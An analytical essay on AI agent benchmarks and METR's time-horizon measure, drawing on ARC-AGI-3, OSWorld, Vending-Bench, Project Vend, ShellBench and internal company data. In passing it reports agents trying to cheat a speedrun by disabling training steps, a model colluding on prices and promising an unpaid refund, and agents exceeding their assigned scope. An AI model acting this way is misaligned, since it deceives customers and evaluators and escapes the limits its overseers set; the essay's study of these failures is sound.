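ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that successful players took a median of 8.1 minutes.

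The foundation said at launch that humans can solve 100% of the games and that leading AI systems score below 1%. These figures measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% figure therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, and as many as eight may have failed it.

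The AI score also depends on how few actions the model takes. For each level it completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a middling player among those who finished the level, and a cap limits the reward for beating it. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level and took twice the human number of actions would score 1.7% for the game. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch in March 2026, 0.50%, so the models had made almost no progress. On METR's curve, that model's 12-hour software horizon would imply a 98% success rate on eight-minute tasks.

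Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

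In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. The model therefore had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn new rules was therefore caused by the scaffold deleting what it had already worked out.

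The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra (99.9%) with GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) used a different scaffold for each model. With the Standard scaffold for both, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

The Standard scaffold is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But Astra's 99.9% score seems more informative about general autonomy, because people would normally use an agent with its memory intact, and the human testers could also remember their thoughts between moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

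The better scaffold was not a set of hints for these games. Such hints can help a lot but may not carry over to other games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers at Duke University had built while studying a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without that scaffold.

### How quickly the counterexamples fell

The table shows how AI scores have changed on four tests. ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of picture puzzles from the same series as the games. Its scores come from the best competition entries, which used specialised systems.

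| Test | Typical human time | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30 seconds | about 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) |
| OSWorld | just under 2 minutes | 12% (April 2024) | 86% (August 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 minutes | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | 20.6% (June 2026) | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) |

AI took years to solve the puzzles that take people 30 seconds, but about six months to solve the games that take people eight minutes. The time a test takes people therefore doesn't determine the order in which AI solves them.

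Some of the progress may come from training on similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier puzzle sets. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or which test it was taking. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept the scored games private and made them unlike the public ones. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but a company could still train its models on thousands of invented games.

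Cost is another reason passing a test may not lead to automation. Astra's run at 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

### What the best models still get wrong

By autumn 2026, the best agents failed only a minority of very short desktop tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld in August, and faulty tasks could account for much of the 14% it failed if the errors Epoch AI found in the benchmark are still there.

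In October, *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 84 simulated robot-control tasks, including handling objects, driving and flying. The agents wrote programs to pick out objects in images, calibrate cameras and calculate motion. But they also moved a robot's arm to the right place without noticing that it had lost the object, repeated movements that weren't working, and stopped because they wrongly believed they had finished. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning can't explain these mistakes.

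Most people could notice a dropped object at once, though very few could calibrate a camera. Noticing the object looks trivial when measured by human time because that measure leaves out years of practice. People have been grasping things since infancy, and evolution prepared them for it. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that adult reasoning was easier to reproduce in computers than a small child's perception and movement, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also rely on knowledge people have from early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and bump into each other.

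Desktop software causes related problems because its designers assumed a user with human eyes and hands. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. A person would follow the ad's close button without thinking. The agent sees the button in a screenshot and correctly decides to click it, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Agents can often avoid the interface by writing code, but this has its own risks. On a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved orders below it. Claude Opus 4.7 used the program's interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals.

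### Can time measure every kind of difficulty?

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, argues that we should expect failures like these because tasks can be hard in many ways that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand would take enormous physical effort, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

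Scholl also proposes testing the measure on people. If a time horizon captured something basic about agency, it should help describe how Isaac Newton differed from other people, and he can't see how it would. Someone replied on the forum that AI may have different limits. Working memory constrains people greatly, but it might explain little about the differences between minds that all had plenty of it. So a measure that doesn't help compare people could still help compare models.

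Another commenter defended the horizon as an observed regularity that doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Researchers rely on scaling laws in the same way, to describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. Scholl accepts that a crude measure can sometimes predict well, but thinks the evidence for scaling laws is stronger. He also doubts that progress on simple, checkable tasks is much help in predicting when AI will make major discoveries, and compares the attempt to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

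The short tasks support Scholl's claim that different kinds of work can't be compared on a single scale of time. In March 2026, the same model had a 12-hour horizon on software but could hardly begin a game that takes people eight minutes. Models could beat these games within months, though, so the results don't support the idea that different kinds of difficulty are lasting barriers. Scholl's argument does little to undermine the trend within software, where the time a task takes people predicts AI success fairly well.

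### What a failed task refutes

METR's claim is about average success on a stated set of tasks, which allows for failures on short ones. One ordinary ten-minute task that agents reliably fail would be enough to refute the stronger claim that agents can do everything that takes people less time than the agents' horizon.

But an average score can hide a complete inability to do one kind of task. Suppose an agent passes every programming task and fails every task that needs a mouse. It scores 90% on a set of 90 programming tasks and 10 mouse tasks, and 10% on a set of 10 programming tasks and 90 mouse tasks. Both scores are correct, but an employer couldn't tell from either one whether the agent could do a particular job.

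General autonomy requires more than good average performance, but it can't require success at everything, because people fail short tasks too. An accountant who can't drive can still run an accounts department. An agent's autonomy depends on how often a weakness interferes with its work and whether the agent notices the weakness.

Suppose 2% of the steps in office work are ones an agent always fails, and that these steps turn up at random. The agent would finish about 67% of jobs with 20 steps, but only 13% of jobs with 100. Trying again wouldn't help. If the agent recognised nine out of ten of these steps and asked someone to do them, it would finish 82% of the 100-step jobs, asking for help about twice per job.

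An unnoticed failure is therefore much stronger evidence against general autonomy than an obvious one. Missing a moving button is a narrow weakness, and a programmer could probably fix it with a faster connection between the screen and the model. An agent that believes an unfinished job is complete, or guesses when it could have asked the user, can ruin work in any field. Yang and colleagues observed the first error in the newest models, and *OSWorld 2.0* describes both errors in models from earlier in 2026.

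No fixed number of counterexamples would settle the matter, because people usually find them by looking for them. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 searches for things that people can do and AI can't, so its games can't show what share of ordinary short tasks agents fail. To estimate that share, researchers would need a random sample of short tasks from many occupations. They would also need to sort the failures by cause. If agents failed five tasks in 100, unrelated causes would suggest scattered gaps, but a shared cause would point to a missing ability, especially if several generations of models kept failing in the same way while their software horizons continued to double.

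## Which abilities do bounded tasks leave out?

Some weaknesses would never appear in METR's results because none of its tasks require the missing ability. Nearly all of the tasks are bounded, meaning that each has a clear goal, a sealed environment and an automatic check at the end. The best agents can now finish some bounded tasks that take people a working week, but an agent that can do this might still be unable to plan a week of work for itself.

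Real jobs often lack these boundaries. As Lee points out, it isn't always clear what needs doing, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good. General autonomy requires at least seven abilities that bounded tasks test poorly or not at all:

| Ability | Why bounded tasks leave it out |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | The instructions already state the goal |
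| Judgement without quick feedback | A program has to be able to score the result as soon as the run ends |
| Learning over weeks | Every run starts from the same state, and nothing the agent learns carries over to the next |
| Keeping a purpose across sessions | The whole task fits into one run |
| Dealing with people who have other interests | The environment contains no other people |
| Managing money | Few tasks have a budget that matters, and waste has no later consequences |
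| Knowing when to stop or ask | Nobody is there to answer, and an agent that stops to ask fails the task |

Most of these gaps follow from using human time as the unit. To time a task, METR needs several people to attempt the same thing and agree on when it is finished. If they each chose their own project, METR could not meaningfully average their times.

Longer tasks would leave room for learning, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to attempt it. METR also says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. It is therefore less likely to write tasks for abilities that seem further off.

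### Designing an evaluation

The designer of an AI evaluation must decide which ability is worth measuring, foresee how an agent might pass by a trick, and judge whether the result would be informative. No program can check those decisions. For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's researchers scored evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

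The same summary also reports a more favourable verdict, in METR's words, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two verdicts conflict only if the bar is usefulness to METR, and Newsroom America doesn't define the bar. A design might be sound enough to discuss at a meeting and still not be worth building. "Useless" is therefore probably too harsh for the newest models' designs, but the summary doesn't support calling them "borderline useful".

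The result would also be easier to interpret with a human baseline. If METR found only one in ten of its own researchers' first drafts useful, a model exactly as good as those researchers would produce ten rejected designs in a row about 35% of the time.

### Grading philosophical arguments

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which tests whether a model can recognise a good idea. A researcher needs to make this judgement many times before an experiment produces any results.

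METR had tested a similar skill two months earlier, in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One of the five tasks was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings (METR, 2026).

A program can compare a model's score with a human rating, but it can't check whether the rating is right. A low result may therefore mean that the model's judgement is poor or just unusual. Suppose three philosophers give an argument 3, 4 and 8 out of ten, for an average of 5. The program would mark a model that gives it 8 as far off, even if the third philosopher noticed something the other two missed. These cases should matter less over many arguments, unless people share a mistake that the models don't make.

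Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Research that experts have to accept

Designing an evaluation is only the start of a research project. An agent could do all the engineering for a study, the part that most resembles METR's tasks, and still reach a result that experts would reject.

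Anthropic found weak judgement even when people worked alongside a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on research problems about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

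By that measure, the model's contribution had nearly doubled. But no report had yet scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", which earlier models had shown too. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. An estimate of how long the work would take a human can't reveal such failures, because a bad plan may take as long to write as a good one.

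### The expenditure horizon

Researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve more money and when to give up on one. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to measure part of this ability, called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is above it. METR converts all costs into dollars, including human labour, running the AI and the computing power for experiments.

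METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

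An invented example shows how the horizon follows from these costs. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% with its first $500, reaches 1% after spending $2,500, and then finds nothing more:

| Budget | Agent's gain | Person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 4% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. It leads early because it finds easy improvements cheaply, but it doesn't find better ones with the remaining money.

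METR had six models work alone from an already highly optimised version of the speedrun and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The whole human effort on the speedrun would have cost an estimated $250,000, about 76 times the highest horizon.

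The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. He called a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as parameter tweaking. The agents also tried to cheat several times, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizons depend heavily on it. If people need 32 hours for each 1% gain, the hypothetical agent's horizon doubles to $5,000. The estimate may also be too low for an already optimised program, since volunteers presumably found many of the easier improvements first. Underestimating the human cost would make the agents look worse than they are.

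Even with accurate costs, the speedrun tests judgement under rather easy conditions. METR chose the goal, and the agent can learn within minutes whether an idea has worked by timing a run. A researcher choosing between two projects may have to wait months to find out whether the chosen one worked. METR's paper also tested fairly old models and didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

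### When a person makes the choices

The expenditure horizon covers only agents working alone. As The Decoder notes, people who use AI wisely should in theory outperform either people or agents alone, but METR's earlier work found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested such teams on a different optimisation problem. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group worked 1.8 times as fast, needing roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

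Better models can therefore make people much more productive at this kind of work. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped relative to no AI. It also can't show whether Fable 5 had better judgement about what to try or carried out the participants' ideas faster.

### Running a business

Running a shop requires several of the abilities that bounded tasks leave out, all at once. The owner has to keep track of orders for months, bargain with suppliers, please customers and avoid running out of money.

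Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated one called Vending-Bench in early 2025. The agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over a run of many millions of tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

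However, some runs included in the average failed completely. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or became fixated on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up, so losing old text was probably not the only cause.

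A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Agents again start with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 ended with just under $5,000 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended with about $8,000. Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 colluded with rival agents on prices and promised a customer a refund that it didn't pay. The score measures only money, so an agent can raise it through conduct that could ruin a real shop.

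In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in 2025. It found unusual products when staff asked for them, but it sold goods below cost and let people talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. In a second phase, newer models with better tools and procedures mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

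A shop has to stay in business every week, while an agent with a 50% time horizon may fail half of its tasks. Project Vend also shows how the missing abilities can interact. The agent knew how to calculate a profit margin, but a customer who wanted a discount could persuade it not to protect its margin.

### Bills, calendars and strangers

ShellBench tests more recent models on smaller personal errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's account of it. The agents work with emails, calendars, receipts, chats, outdated information and phishing messages. The researchers drew on more than ten million anonymised interactions with agents and ran each task three times under identical conditions.

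The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with the length of the task:

| Mistake | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the need to collect a child from school | 79.5% |
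| Recommending a duplicate or incorrect bill payment | 40.3% |
| Failing to recognise and hide a confidential bank token | 18.6% |

Each figure comes from a single situation, so it doesn't give the error rate for childcare or bills in general. The childcare case is the most telling because a parent would plan the day around the school run without anyone mentioning it. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement, and a checker that looked only at the result would pass them.

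The scaffold also made a large difference. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one scaffold and 38.1% in another. The researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which might do better or worse.

### Learning on the job

No test measures learning over weeks as directly as Vending-Bench measures running a business. A model's parameters usually stay fixed during use, so an agent can carry something from one session to the next only by keeping notes or a record of its work. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that such a record can matter a lot within a single game, but the game takes people eight minutes, so the results are weak evidence about learning over a month in a job.

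METR's maintainers finished issues in their own project five to 18 times as fast as contractors who were new to it, which suggests how much knowledge of a project can matter. If agents can't build up similar knowledge, they will have to learn the project again in every session.

A suitable test would give an agent the same job for four weeks, then compare its work in the fourth week with that of a fresh copy of the same model given the same tasks but not the earlier notes. If the experienced agent did no better, its notes would not have helped. If it did worse, it might have recorded an early mistake and kept relying on it. People would have to score some of the work, but the test would separate what the agent learned on the job from the ability the model had on the first day.

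### Knowing when to stop or ask

On a bounded task, an agent that is unsure should always guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than no answer. At work, the costs are different. Suppose a correct result is worth $100, a wrong one that looks finished costs $400 to repair, and asking a colleague first costs $10 of the colleague's time. If *p* is the chance that the agent is right, and an agent that asks leaves the job to the colleague, working without asking is better when:

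100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) > −10

An agent should carry on if its chance of success, *p*, is above 78%, so it should ask at 50% and carry on at 90%. To follow this rule, the agent has to know roughly how likely it is to be right, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure whether it knows this.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers find agents often need close supervision, because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The agents also still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

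OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. One possible reason is that launching a run requires committing computing power before knowing whether the settings are right.

The agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. So software work inside a company can be harder for agents than work with no obvious automatic check, and these results don't fit a simple division between technical skill and judgement. The tasks may also differ in length and in how strictly people judged them.

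In tests in 2026, agents pursued goals beyond their assigned scope and coordinated with one another, which makes it hard to argue that agents only follow instructions or can't work together. But an employer could rely on autonomous agents only if they also stayed within the job, which these agents failed to do.

### Do these abilities grow with the horizon?

Long bounded tasks already require small amounts of the missing abilities. An agent that spends hours on a bug has to choose what to investigate next, drop ideas that aren't working and remember its goal. If choosing a project uses the same skills on a larger scale, longer horizons should bring better judgement too.

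Some results fit this. Within a year, the evaluations that models designed went from clearly below the bar on METR's scale to borderline above it. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a longer software horizon than Claude Opus 4.5, also earned much more in Vending-Bench 2. But Vending-Bench is scored automatically, so it is weaker evidence about judgement than METR's human ratings.

The main reason to expect the abilities to improve at different rates is how developers train models. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately targeted both fields, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

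Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without access to outside tools. That could be because developers hadn't concentrated on this kind of test. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can't settle the question either, because it only includes benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. This excludes tests such as WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' websites. These votes depend partly on taste, which is closer to the missing judgement than solving a mathematics problem is.

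The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that judgement can lag well behind output. The estimated human time to reproduce the participants' work rose from 8.4 to 15 days between one model and the next, but Anthropic still saw the failures of judgement it had seen in earlier models. It did not publish a comparable number for judgement in that comparison, so its description is consistent with either slow improvement or none.

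These abilities probably don't all improve at the same rate. Keeping track of a goal is part of any long task and seems likely to improve with the horizon. Judging whether an idea is new or worth pursuing may improve more slowly, because developers have fewer reliable ways to reward it. There is too little evidence to say whether learning over weeks will improve with the horizon.

Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Comparing models of similar age and time horizon could help. If their judgement differed widely, for example because only one developer had trained for it, the horizon would be a poor guide to judgement. If their judgement was nearly always similar, even when their training differed, METR's chart would deserve more trust as a measure of general autonomy.

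## Does AI use inside companies show the same growth?

Companies can record how often agents succeed at the work their own staff need done, which often has the vague goals and hidden context that METR's tasks lack. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argued that records from OpenAI and Google contradict METR's chart. On his reading, horizons on real work are far shorter than the chart suggests and are growing much more slowly.

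### A gap of more than thirtyfold

Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He compares these figures with extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so forecasters use a new model's index score to estimate its horizon. Those estimates are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

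Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers probably had stronger models by October, so those models might have a longer measured horizon, but an index score isn't enough to determine how much longer.

A larger part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would shrink the gap to a factor of about four at Google and three at OpenAI. The maintainers in METR's small comparison were five to 18 times as fast as newcomers, which would leave a gap of between two and eight times. This explanation only works if the companies' estimates refer to people who already know the project. If they refer to a typical programmer,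 messier tasks and stricter judgement have to explain nearly all of the gap.

METR had already accepted that its tasks probably overestimate the models' real performance. Developers can train on any task that a program can grade, so to avoid this METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for their own training, which it described as hard in its January note.

If both horizons grow at the same rate, a 33-fold gap means a delay of only about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time. The growth rate therefore matters more to Naam's argument than the size of the gap, but Google's data can't measure it because they cover a single period. His claim that the gap is widening is based on data from OpenAI, where he finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

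The extrapolated horizons grow fast almost entirely because of how they are calculated. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measures its own progress at 16.4 index points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the best models. If the horizon doubles with every five points, these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months, regardless of what happens in real work.

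### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

A task could count as a success even if a person helped the agent. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded at 40% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 20% unaided. METR's agents get no help, so these success rates are too high to compare with its chart.

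OpenAI's November update uses a revised method and describes tasks that agents completed on their own. Joining the two reports into one series would therefore mix different measures. The update gives these success rates, to which the table adds the horizons they would imply on METR's curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
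| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The calculation treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and fits a logistic curve to the two success rates. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in the original chart. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, a doubling time of about 19 months.

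Both growth rates come from the same four percentages. The log-odds of success rose by 1.28 on the longer tasks and 1.05 on the shorter ones, so the curve of success against task length became flatter, which slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. Naam's conclusion about growth may therefore depend heavily on his choice of 80%.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in success rates, because it is far shorter than the tasks in either group. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The 50% horizon would barely change, from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes.

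Naam's estimate is better founded than the one in the table because he used OpenAI's monthly data, and it is partly a coincidence that both come to 16 minutes. He also corrected for faults in the agents' tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. For example, if a tenth of all requests were impossible, an agent that completed 72% of all requests would have completed 80% of the possible ones. On the October curve in the table, that would double the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 32. Naam reports that the uncertainty about these corrections doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

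### People choose what to hand over

METR tests old and new models on largely the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may change as the models improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise in success rates.

The kind of work has changed considerably. In January 2026, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with especially large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Both are fairly easy for agents. In the November figures, they succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and, as iXBT reports, 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models.

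Suppose an agent succeeds at 75% of monitoring tasks and questions and at 30% of programming tasks. If monitoring and questions grow from 10% to 40% of its work, its overall success rate rises from about 35% to 48% without the agent improving at anything. At OpenAI, the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points. A similar change in the mix of those tasks could account for more than half of that rise.

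Researchers may also give stronger models harder work, which would hide progress. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Length alone barely distorts the comparison, because longer tasks move into another length group, but vaguer tasks of the same length lower the success rate.

A rise in the share of requests that no agent could complete as stated could affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Suppose that share rises from 5% to 15% while the agents' horizon on feasible tasks doubles twice. With the slope of 0.60 used earlier, the measured 50% horizon would triple, but the 80% horizon would grow by only about 12%. OpenAI's figures have roughly this pattern. They would also have it if agents had improved less at short tasks than at long ones, in which case Naam would be right that reliability is lagging.

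Other changes could distort the growth rate too:

| Possible change or error | Effect on measured growth |
|---|---|
| Researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it | Exaggerates it |
| Researchers hand over vaguer or harder tasks of the same length | Hides it |
| Researchers step in less often on tasks the agent could already finish alone | Exaggerates growth in unaided success |
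| Estimates of human time gradually come to assume that the person has AI help | Hides it, because the same task counts as shorter |
| Estimates of human time contain large random errors | Exaggerates it, because the errors flatten the curve |
| Newer models make mistakes that the classifier is less likely to notice | Exaggerates it |
| The classifier sets aside more open-ended work as uncertain | Exaggerates it, if agents fail more of that work |

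A constant error in the estimates of human time would leave the doubling time unchanged, as it does for METR's chart.

OpenAI could settle much of this by having an older and a newer model attempt the same random sample of past requests. People who didn't know which model had done the work could then judge the results. The tasks would still be real, but the growth rate would no longer depend on what researchers choose to delegate.

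### Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research inside the company. It also reports that some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists the assessment of automation at Google DeepMind as one of three new assessments, so there is no earlier edition to measure growth against.

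Naam's nine-minute figure fits these findings, but the lack of overall acceleration is weak evidence about horizons. A research project has many steps, and one slow step can hold up the rest. If agents took over 30% of the work and did it instantly, the project would still take 70% as long as before. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to limit progress more as agents take over the other work.

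The two companies' horizons aren't directly comparable either, because Naam gives an adjusted figure for OpenAI but an unadjusted one for Google. The gap between nine and 16 minutes may reflect the adjustment as much as a difference between the agents.

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published the same kind of detail. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but that Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind that conclusion. Naam calls the redaction irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Because of the redaction, outsiders also can't check whether agents at Anthropic have longer horizons on real work than those at OpenAI.

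### Why running time is a different quantity

OpenAI also publishes how long its agents run, and that running time has grown much faster than any horizon. In October, its agents ran for 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of running as one agent workday. That was about 11 times as much as in May, so running time doubled roughly every six weeks.

Those 5.7 workdays come to nearly 46 hours of running time a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because OpenAI adds up the time of agents running at the same time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during the day's peak, and over a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who starts eight agents instead of one may get eight times as much running time, even if none of the eight can complete a longer task than before. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the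 result as agents carrying out work in parallel for a human researcher, rather than an AI researcher pursuing its own scientific ideas.

The running time of a single agent doesn't measure its horizon either, because agents work at different speeds from people and from each other. Users also decide when to interrupt, so runs may get longer because users trust the agent more or check on it less.

Spending has similar limitations. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from about $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. The increase could reflect more agents, more expensive models or longer tasks.

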